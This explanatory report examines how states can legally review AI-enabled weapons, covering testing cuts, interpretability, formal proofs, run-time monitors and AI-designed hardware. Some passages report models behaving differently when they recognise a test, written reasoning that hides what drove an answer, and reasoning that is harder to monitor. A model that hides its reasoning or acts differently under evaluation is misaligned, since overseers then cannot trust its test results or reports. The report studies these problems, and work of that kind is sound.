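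If a late review finds the drone unreliable near civilians, the ministry may face expensive choices. It can pay for a redesign, restrict the drone's use so much that it is hardly worth having, or abandon it. Sari and Evans fear that officials who badly need the weapon will instead look for a more convenient reading of the law. They want the ministry to give companies detailed legal requirements much earlier. The ministry's legal review team would be a natural choice for this work, but it has no mandate to advise industry in general and is already stretched.

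In November 2025 the AI centre of Britain's defence ministry announced the AI Model Arena, an online platform where suppliers can test their models on military tasks. The platform may help officials compare products, but it would be more useful to a reviewer if the government chose the test data and kept some of it secret, as American testers have to.

In *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025), Assaad and Dorsey write that developers and armed forces have often sidelined rigorous testing for the sake of speed, and that states should require suppliers to prove legal compliance as a condition of purchase. This would give companies a strong reason to share their data. But a company that has to prove its product lawful will present its most favourable results, so the state would still need its own testers to check them.

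### Fewer people to check the tests

The United States has been reducing its capacity to do that checking. The services run their own operational tests, while a separate Pentagon office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the test plans for major programmes and judges whether the testing was adequate. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had employed 94 people until then.

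Hegseth expected the change to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025), and argued that the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Former senior defence officials agreed that weapons might reach the forces faster but warned of losing independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. In November 2025 Hegseth also ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline its requirements.

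Some evidence supports the critics. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that GAO found staff cuts had led to weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in their effectiveness, suitability and survivability. A reviewer can attach a condition to an approval because of a known weakness, but not because of one that nobody has written down.

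Outsiders can also check less than before. Terrill (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was ending its public reports on weapons testing. The watchdog group POGO has archived the testing office's earlier annual reports, which it says the public can no longer easily find.

A different office, that of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, issues guidance on testing AI. Its Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in military AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. GAO auditors found that only three of the division's ten authorised posts were filled in February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly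 because the division was busy writing guidance on generative AI.

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. The services and agencies do most of the testing, but they need common methods, and the division's three staff members can write and update only a limited amount of guidance. In the audit, published on 14 October 2026, GAO recommended that the department address the division's staffing needs.

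### Advisers inside companies

Another way to deal with late reviews and scarce testers is to place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, as Wood and Hamilton propose for the United States and other NATO countries in *Winning by the Rules* (2026). The advisers would advise the company when asked, but could not approve or block anything.

Wood and Hamilton propose running review alongside development because learned systems change so quickly. A company may retrain its network on new data from the front and have the next version ready before testers have finished with the last one. A small change in the data can also alter the network's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. If review starts only when the weapon is ready for use, they argue, the armed forces fall far behind the technology, and any fault reviewers find may force the company to rework every version built since.

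An adviser could be very useful early in development. In the second month of work on the tank recogniser, for example, they might ask where the army intends to use it and whether the training pictures come from similar places. The company could correct the pictures easily then, but a year later it might have built several more versions on the same mistake.

The main objection is that someone who works closely with a company may become less willing to criticise it. An adviser who has helped shape a weapon for two years has some interest in seeing it approved. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that some of those employees had not passed on important information to the regulator.

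Wood and Hamilton's advisers would have less power than the Boeing employees, since the government would still carry out the review. The arrangement would be safer if advisers never helped review weapons they had worked on. Advisers should also not know what is in the independent test data, because even a well-meant hint could help the company prepare for it.

A harder problem is that the company decides when to consult its adviser. A careful firm would probably do so often, but the weapons that most need the attention come from careless firms, which might hardly ask at all. The proposal could therefore improve good products and speed up their review, but it cannot replace the government's right to see the data.

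### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies and governments can also disagree about whether a system is fit for use in weapons. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the most advanced models available were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

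The Pentagon holds that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Its January 2026 strategy calls for models without usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, according to GAO. The legal blog Inside Government Contracts reports that the department planned to write permission for "any lawful use" into its contracts.

On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the decision still stood in mid-November. In August, however, a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

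These judgments concern the government's powers over a supplier, not whether Claude could control a weapon reliably. Under the law of war, the state must decide that. A contract that allows any lawful use leaves a reviewer to work out which uses are lawful. The maker's warning that its model is unreliable would be relevant evidence, whatever the contract allowed. The reviewer would also need test results to compare with that warning, but the Pentagon's manual on operational testing does not yet cover generative AI.

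## Can interpretability tools or formal proofs fill the gap?

Testers can only try a weapon in conditions they think of. An explanation of how the weapon works could suggest others to a reviewer, but only if it is true of the system and predicts failures in conditions that nobody has tested.

For the tank recogniser, "the network responds to muddy ground" is an explanation that is both true and useful for predicting failures. It implies that the network will miss a tank on a paved road and may attack a bus in a wet field, and testers can check both predictions in a day. "The network looks for gun barrels" would be more reassuring, but it is false. Nobody could predict a failure by reading a printout of all the weights, even though the printout would be accurate.

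### Heat maps over images

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind starts from the network's score for "tank", *S*. For each pixel *xᵢ*, the computer calculates how quickly the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

importance of pixel *i* = |∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*|

This calculation is almost the same as the one the computer performs in training, except that it varies the pixels instead of the weights.

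Heat maps can expose an accidental cue. In the 2016 husky experiment, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin then showed the students which parts of each picture the classifier had relied on, and the snow stood out. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3 out of 27, and the number who suggested snow as the cue rose from 12 to 25. A reviewer who saw the mud highlighted under every tank would probably also realize that the classifier was relying on it.

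But some heat maps depend little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. This destroys what the network has learned, so an accurate explanation should change too. The simple maps described above did change, as did those from GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed.

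The researchers also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones, yet some of their heat maps highlighted plausible parts of the image. An edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using a network, produced images very similar to these heat maps. A heat map that neatly outlines a tank might therefore show only that the photograph contains a tank.

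Other researchers have since questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), even uninformative maps can score well on it. So a method that fails the test deserves suspicion, but passing is weak evidence that its maps are accurate.

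*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment closer to a reviewer's problem. The researchers trained networks to rely on a false cue, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use, with the help of various explanations. None of the explanations helped people detect a cue that the researchers had not mentioned. Even when they had mentioned it, only one method helped, and only with cues that people could see. That method measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user has named in advance.

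The snow in the husky experiment was easy to see and filled the background. A reviewer might miss a fainter cue, such as a slight blur from one camera. If none of the sample pictures contained mud, no heat map could highlight it.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular feature-attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at tasks such as identifying false cues. They point out that running the network many times can work better, once someone has decided exactly what they want to know. For example, engineers could cut the tanks out of the muddy photographs, paste them onto pictures of asphalt and count how many the network still recognises. If the share fell from 99% to 30%, the reviewer would have a true and useful explanation without a heat map, but someone would first have to suspect that the network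 was relying on the ground.

Heat maps may also be least reliable in unfamiliar surroundings, where a reviewer most needs them. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that one family of methods, which explains an answer by selecting a small set of image patches, performs poorly when images differ from the training data. In medicine, according to *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), no known earlier study had tested whether explanations catch a network's individual errors at a new hospital better than its own confidence score does.

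### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA ran its Explainable AI research programme from 2017 to 2021. Its teams tried to make learned systems easier to explain without making them less accurate, and to help people judge when to trust them. Wood credits the programme with much of the growing visibility of explainable AI research.

David Gunning and colleagues summarised the results in 2021, after the teams had run studies with more than 10,000 participants. People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave them. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and explanations that took too much effort to understand could make them do worse. The teams found no single method that suited every user and task.

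The fact that people like explanations is not evidence that the explanations are true. Explanations did help participants most when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases, which is more encouraging for reviewers. But participants mostly worked on tasks that researchers had prepared, so the result may not hold in the unplanned situations a reviewer has to worry about.

### Tracing the computation inside a network

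Some researchers try to follow the network's calculation itself. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* describes the aim as reverse-engineering the model's internal algorithm. Researchers break a network into components and work out what each one does. They then test that explanation by altering a component and checking whether the output changes as expected.

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced part of InceptionV1, an image classifier, in this way. A unit that responded to cars took its input from units that responded to windows in the upper part of the image and wheels in the lower part. A similar trace of the tank recogniser might show that its score depended on tracks, a turret and a brown texture along the bottom.

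Language models are harder to trace because many of their units respond to several unrelated things. In 2025 Anthropic researchers described the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku using a much larger set of "features", each of which mostly stood for one thing. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that features for Texas led to the answer "Austin". Replacing these with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". But the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

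A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It averages, over many positions in text, how small changes inside the model affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, with a public demonstration on the model Qwen3.6-27B. They present it as preliminary work.

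Two leading interpretability groups have scaled back their ambition to understand whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it can measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

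The practical approach helped in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test, some of the misbehaviour returned. Such evidence would be important to a reviewer assessing a language model that plans attacks, because it would show that the clean test results were partly due to the model recognising the test.

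The auditors knew what they were looking for, though. These tools can help confirm a suspicion, but none can yet certify that a large network has no other unexpected behaviours. A target recogniser is much smaller than a language model and may be easier to trace, but most of the recent progress has been on language models.

### When a model explains itself

A language model can also write out its reasoning, which is far easier to read than a trace of its features. But the written reasoning can differ from the process that produced the answer.

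In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. A model that switched to the hinted answer when given the hint had evidently used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar mismatch in arithmetic. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

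A targeting model could recommend a strike because of a person's name, then produce a report that cites only phone records. The report might be detailed and consistent with the evidence, but a lawyer who read it would not learn that the recommendation was based on the name.

Newer models make written reasoning less useful as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

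Testers can check some of a model's explanations by experiment. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) describes a method for models that receive two kinds of input, such as an image and a text. Testers give the model each input alone and note which one produces the same answer as both together. Suppose a model identifies a rocket launcher, and its explanation cites both camera and radar data. If the camera image alone leads to the same answer and the radar data alone does not, the reviewer has reason to doubt that the radar contributed anything.

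### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification offers another kind of evidence. Engineers state a property in mathematical terms, and a computer tries to prove that the system always has it. The proof need not explain why the network works, but it covers every input in the stated range, including untested ones.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers compressed a very large table of advice into 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 internal units, takes in five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

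In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks. One property, roughly stated, is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. They proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied. The computer also found a case in which one network violated another property, which gave the engineers a specific fault to fix.

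The proof is possible because each unit passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Once the computer fixes which of the two cases applies to each unit, the network reduces to ordinary linear arithmetic. But 300 units with two cases each allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The computer avoids checking them all by calculating the highest and lowest values each unit could receive, which rules out most combinations at once.

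In the worst case, the work of verifying a network still grows exponentially with the number of units, so large networks are hard to verify. By 2022, an annual competition for verification tools included an image classifier with 138 million weights, though the properties to be proved covered only tiny changes to a picture. The tools have probably improved since then.

For image classifiers, engineers usually try to prove that small changes do not affect the answer. Given a photograph *x*, they ask whether the network assigns the same label to every picture *x′* that satisfies

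|*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

where *ε* might be 2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Such a proof rules out some kinds of deception, but it covers only one photograph and its near-copies. A recogniser that detects mud could pass for every photograph in the test set, because no picture of a paved road is within two brightness levels of a picture of a muddy field.

Ideally, reviewers would have a proof that the weapon never misidentifies a civilian. But to state that property, engineers would need to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a civilian. If they had such a definition, they could have programmed it directly instead of training a network.

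A picture may also not contain enough information to tell a civilian from a fighter. A farmer carrying a rifle to protect his sheep could look identical to a fighter carrying the same rifle to an ambush, but the law treats them differently because of what they are doing. Wood and Rebera argue that people respond to such situations with a kind of judgement that nobody can reduce to rules. If people could reduce it to rules, they reason, engineers would probably have built those rules into the machine already.

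Engineers can prove a narrower property instead, such as that the weapon never fires while its person detector gives a score above 0.1. But the proof covers only the score, so if the detector gives 0.02 to a child under a blanket, the weapon can fire without violating the property.

### Proofs about ordinary code

Engineers can more easily say what ordinary software should do, but proving that it does so used to be extremely laborious. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

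AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes proofs that the company and its partner Theorem produced about 123 open-source software libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into proofs about every possible input up to a certain size, and a separate program, the proof checker Rocq, confirmed each step. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs it found.

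EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 entry points into the libraries, the compiled program finishes normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee assumes a program that does one thing at a time, on a RISC-V chip, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of the Linux operating system.

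Weapon software often departs from these assumptions. It may run several tasks at once, respond to sensors within milliseconds and use a different chip. Some of these gaps are closing. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering the full run of a Linux program on x86, a much more common type of chip.

A harder problem is that software can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Patriot's software counted time in tenths of a second, but stored the number 0.1 with an error of about 0.000000095. After 100 hours it had counted 3.6 million tenths, so its time was off by 0.34 seconds, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. A proof that the software would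 never crash could not have revealed this fault, because the fault did not make it crash.

Engineers could have proved or disproved a different property, that the clock stays accurate to within a hundredth of a second for as long as the battery runs, but someone would have had to think of it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right property and modelling the system correctly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the related point that automated tools rarely detect violations of a program's unwritten rules. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

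A reviewer who receives a proof should ask for a plain-language statement of what it proves and a list of its assumptions. A proof that a guidance program never crashes is useful, but the reviewer still needs evidence that the program guides the missile to the right place.

### Run-time monitors

Engineers can also leave the learned system unexplained and add a simpler run-time monitor that repeatedly compares the system's position, speed or planned action with fixed limits. If the system is about to cross a limit, the monitor overrides it and switches to a simple fallback, such as turning back or holding fire.

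The US Air Force already uses this idea with human pilots, whose decisions cannot be fully explained either. Since 2014 many F-16s have carried software that predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a map of the terrain and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. The software has saved more than ten pilots, several of whom had lost consciousness, without needing to determine why they were flying towards the ground. The safety limits on the X-62A worked similarly.

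A monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres a second towards the edge of its permitted area. If the monitor checks the drone's position ten times a second, the drone can travel 5 metres between checks. If the satellite position could be wrong by 20 metres and the drone needs 150 metres to turn, the monitor has to order the turn at least 175 metres before the edge. Because this rule is short and exact, engineers can prove that the monitor follows it, whatever the neural network does.

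The proof depends on those numbers being right. An enemy who sends false satellite signals could increase the position error from 20 metres to 2 kilometres, and the monitor would then enforce the boundary in the wrong place. The fallback also has to be safe. A drone can usually turn back, but a missile two seconds from impact may have no safe place to divert to.

A monitor might also watch for signs that the learned system is in a situation it cannot handle. Boothby, writing for the Lieber Institute, wants testers to establish whether an AI system reliably alerts its operator when it is not working as designed. Such an alert would help with a broken camera or corrupted software, but not with the tank recogniser in a muddy field, where everything would appear normal.

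Monitors work best for limits that a simple sensor can measure, such as a line on a map, a time of day or the number of shots fired. Many of the law's limits can't be measured this way. Article 41 of the Protocol, for instance, forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloths at an unarmed US Navy drone, and the people watching its video understood that they were surrendering. A monitor would need to recognise a white cloth, raised hands or a dropped rifle, and to distinguish surrender from ordinary activity such as hanging out laundry. Engineers would probably have to train another neural network to do that, which would give the reviewer two opaque systems to assess.

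## What if an AI designed the hardware?

A weapon with no neural network can still have parts that nobody can explain, such as a wing, an antenna or a warhead casing whose shape came from an optimisation program.

### Does it matter in law who designed a weapon?

Article 36 concerns what would happen if forces used a weapon, and does not mention who or what designed it. A warhead that scatters fragments over two hectares endangers the same civilians whether an engineer or a computer designed its casing. Under the ICRC guide, reviewers should begin with a full technical description, but a developer can describe the dimensions and materials of a computer-generated casing as well as those of any other.

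A few rules do refer to design, and these are harder to apply. For example, states may not use laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. If engineers asked a program for a laser that disables cameras, and the best-scoring result also destroyed eyes, they could argue that nobody had designed it to blind anyone. The same protocol exempts blinding that is incidental to lawful use, including use against optical equipment, so the reviewer would need to know what the engineers had asked for. The scoring formula they gave the program would be good evidence. But if the armed forces learned of the effect and planned to exploit it, their plans should probably outweigh the formula.

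### Chemical and biological weapons

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons explicitly address origin. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". States may hold them only in types and quantities they can justify for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. A water company may therefore keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army that loads chlorine into shells has made chemical weapons.

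The test of purpose also covers substances that nobody had thought of when states wrote the treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals by name, but the lists mainly determine what states must declare and inspectors must check. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal with a nerve agent that was on none of the lists. It was still a chemical weapon, and states added agents of that family to the lists the following year. An unlisted poison proposed by an AI would also be a chemical weapon, and a reviewer could reject a weapon that used it without trials or an explanation of how the poison worked.

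### A circuit that nobody could fully trace

For most other weapons, the reviewer needs evidence about how they behave, and lawyers tend to assume that the physical parts are easy to assess. A 2019 post on the ICRC's blog contrasts AI with a weapon's physical elements, on the assumption that people know how those elements work. This is true of an ordinary artillery shell, but an experiment from the 1990s shows that it is not true of all hardware.

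*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) described a circuit that distinguishes a tone of about 1,000 cycles a second from one of about 10,000. Thompson allowed the circuit a block of 100 cells on a reprogrammable chip. A string of 1,800 ones and zeros set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. Many people thought the task was impossible. The circuit had no clock to time the tones, and each cell reacted in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones.

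A computer began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored how much the chip's average output differed between the two tones. It then kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining high-scoring strings and changing a few digits at random. After 5,000 rounds, which took two to three weeks, the chip produced a steady five volts for one tone and zero for the other.

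Thompson then held the output of individual cells constant to find out which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the result, yet the circuit worked less well when their output was held constant. They were probably influencing their neighbours through the power supply or stray electromagnetic fields.

The circuit was also sensitive to its surroundings. It worked perfectly across the roughly 10°C temperature range in which it had evolved, with the chip's case at around 31°C. When Thompson warmed the case to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. Loading the same string into a different corner of the chip cut the circuit's score by about 7%. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

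Later measurements showed that the circuit's activity stopped completely within 20 nanoseconds of the start of each pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, its output depended on how long the pulse had lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate components behaved the same way. The researchers guessed that a tiny electrical charge was building up or draining away somewhere in the chip, but could not confirm it.

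Some circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, which half-second tests would never reveal. The researchers concluded that such a change was very unlikely in this circuit because each pulse returned it to the same fixed state. A reviewer may therefore be able to rule out a particular danger without a complete explanation of the design, if engineers understand the part relevant to that danger.

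### An antenna that NASA measured and flew

NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes a more reassuring case. Space Technology 5 (ST5) was a mission of three small satellites that needed antennas to communicate with the ground. Engineers wrote two evolutionary programs that generated different bent-wire shapes, simulated the radio signal each would produce and kept the best. The resulting antennas looked rather like crumpled paper clips.

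The engineers built the best antenna from each program and started testing them for flight. During those tests, the satellites' planned orbit changed, so they had to send signals in directions that the first antennas covered poorly. The engineers made small changes to the programs, mostly to the scoring, and had a new antenna within about a month. The satellites launched with it on 22 March 2006.

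Nobody had to justify each bend in the wire, because engineers can test the antenna directly. They can put it in a room that absorbs radio echoes and measure its signal in every direction. Covering the half of the sky above the antenna in 5-degree steps takes fewer than 1,400 readings per frequency, and the signal changes gradually between readings. Engineers can also shake, heat and cool the antenna to check that it will survive launch and the conditions in orbit.

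The two cases differ in how well people understood the physics. NASA's engineers could predict the antenna's signal from its shape, even if they would never have thought of that shape. Thompson's circuit relied on effects that no simulation reproduced. A reviewer could check any generated part by comparing a simulation based only on the drawings with measurements of the finished object. If the two disagree, something the engineers left out is affecting how the part works.

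The consequences of failure also differ. A faulty antenna on ST5 could have made NASA lose contact with a satellite, while a missile with a faulty part could hit a village.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Engineers now use similar methods to design parts of radio chips. They divide a small area into a grid of tiles, and a program varies which tiles are metal until the part meets its specification. The result looks like a QR code. The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes Kaushik Sengupta, a Princeton professor who designs such chips: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced that Sengupta would direct a $10 million government and industry project on the subject.

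The university lists civilian uses such as satellite communication and self-driving cars, but weapons also need high-frequency radio parts. Britain's Brimstone missile, for example, finds vehicles with a radar that works at about 94 gigahertz (GHz), within the range these researchers study.

In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) write that how these structures work "has received little study". If a part performs differently after manufacture, engineers have no established way to find out why.

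Measuring AI-designed hardware can partly explain how it works. In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) studied an AI-designed filter that passes signals up to 7 GHz and blocks them above 9.5 GHz. They moved a glass probe across it in steps of less than half a millimetre to map the electric field. At the frequencies the filter passes, the signal followed a continuous path of metal tiles, much as it would in a conventional filter, and unconnected tiles beside the path seemed to slow it down.

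Language models can also help. Zhou and Sengupta asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe each of 22 layouts as an ordinary circuit, working from text versions without a calculator or simulator. It identified which tiles were connected in all 22 layouts, but its numerical estimates were less accurate. In the eight layouts that an optimisation program had designed to match circuits to one another, it typically underestimated the frequencies of features by about 16%. It also misjudged the intended frequency of all five designs made for 40 GHz.

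This explanation is more useful than most that language models give of their own reasoning, because engineers can test it. Zhou and Sengupta simulated the circuits exactly as the model had described them and found that most of the error came from its reading of the layout, not its arithmetic. The model then repaired seven faulty designs, using at most five simulations and changing at most twelve tiles for each. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. The researchers checked these repairs in simulation, so the results do not show how well manufactured chips would work.

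Engineers may also be able to ask for a more familiar design from the start. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) cites work by Sengupta on AI-designed amplifiers with a "controllable architectural style" that ranges from classical to non-intuitive. An arms maker could accept slightly worse performance to get a layout its engineers can follow, at least in parts where a fault would be dangerous.

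### Effects that show up on every shot

Testers can measure much of what a reviewer needs to know about an AI-designed warhead without knowing why its shape works. They can record the pressure at various distances, collect the fragments and see how far they flew. These effects occur in every firing, so even a few firings are informative. If the distance at which fragments are dangerous varies by about 5% from shot to shot, 25 firings are enough to estimate the average to within about 2%.

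Reviewers can also assess most wounds through testing, and an explanation of why the AI chose the casing's shape would add little to the results. The ICRC guide advises reviewers to consider the expected size of the wound and the likely death rate, and recommends that they have the power to order tests. US Army rules let the Army's senior lawyer require a weapon's developer to supply wound studies.

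Measurement is less reliable if a weapon injures people in an unfamiliar way. The guide lists further questions for such weapons, including whether a reasonably equipped hospital could treat the injuries and whether they would permanently alter victims' bodies or minds. Testing will not reveal damage that takes ten years to appear, and reviewers would need some understanding of how the weapon causes harm to predict it.

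Rare faults are a different problem. If one warhead in a million explodes when somebody drops it, 25 firings will almost certainly reveal nothing.

### Fuzes and the paths to failure

Besides setting off a munition, a fuze has to prevent it from exploding too early. The fuze is normally locked in a safe state, and it "arms" once it is ready to fire. The US standard *MIL-STD-1316E* limits how often its safety system may fail:

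- Before anyone deliberately starts the arming process, no more than one fuze in a million may arm or go off.
- Before a munition leaves the barrel, no more than one in ten thousand may arm.
- After that, until the munition is a safe distance away, no more than one in a thousand may arm.

To demonstrate the first of these limits by trials alone, engineers would have to test about three million fuzes without a failure. The standard therefore requires them to calculate the rates and verify them by testing and analysis as far as is practical. Fuze designers at NAWCWD, a US Navy weapons centre, say that conservative design rules exist because the true rate is hard to determine with confidence.

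One way to calculate the rate is a fault tree. Engineers start with the event they want to prevent, such as a fuze arming in storage, and work backwards through everything that could cause it. If a fuze has two locks, each of which fails once in a thousand times, and both have to fail before it arms, the chance is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

This meets the limit only if the locks fail independently. If a hard knock breaks both at once in one fuze in 100,000, the total rises to about 11 in a million. Engineers will include the knock in the calculation only if they know it affects both locks. They also use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they take each component and work out what would happen if it broke.

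Both methods assume that someone understands how the parts affect one another. An engineer who drew a fault tree for Thompson's circuit from its wiring diagram would leave out the unconnected cells, because they appear to do nothing. The calculation could be free of mistakes and still give a failure rate far too low.

A later version of the standard, revision F (2017), requires at least two independent safety features, a fault-tree analysis, and tests in which engineers deliberately defeat a safety feature. Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026), in *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, list it as the latest version and report that work on revision G has begun. The board is also preparing a new procedure for fault-tree analysis.

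These standards mainly protect the soldiers who store, carry and fire munitions, and a fuze that does not comply may still be lawful. But lawyers can learn from how the standards make approval depend on a design that engineers can analyse, which is closer to requiring an explanation than anything in Article 36. The standards also suggest a sensible division of labour, in which a program generates the wing or the casing and engineers design the locks.

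### Heat, age and unexploded munitions

Armies may keep munitions for decades, often in hot or damp depots. Engineers cannot wait that long for test results, so they speed up ageing with heat. As a rule of thumb, many chemical reactions double in speed with every 10°C increase, so 15 months at 60°C can stand in for 20 years at 20°C. This works for a rubber seal if engineers know that it fails through that kind of reaction. A circuit that relies on a tiny electrical charge might drift for some other reason, and the heat test could miss this.

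Optimisation can make hardware age worse. A program that scores a bracket only on strength and weight will tend to remove any metal that adds no strength when the bracket is new. An experienced engineer might have left some of that metal to allow for rust. The score will include corrosion only if engineers think to add it.

Thompson similarly proposed evolving the tone circuit on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that scored well on every chip would be less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Thompson acknowledged that this might not work, since nobody could include every combination of conditions.

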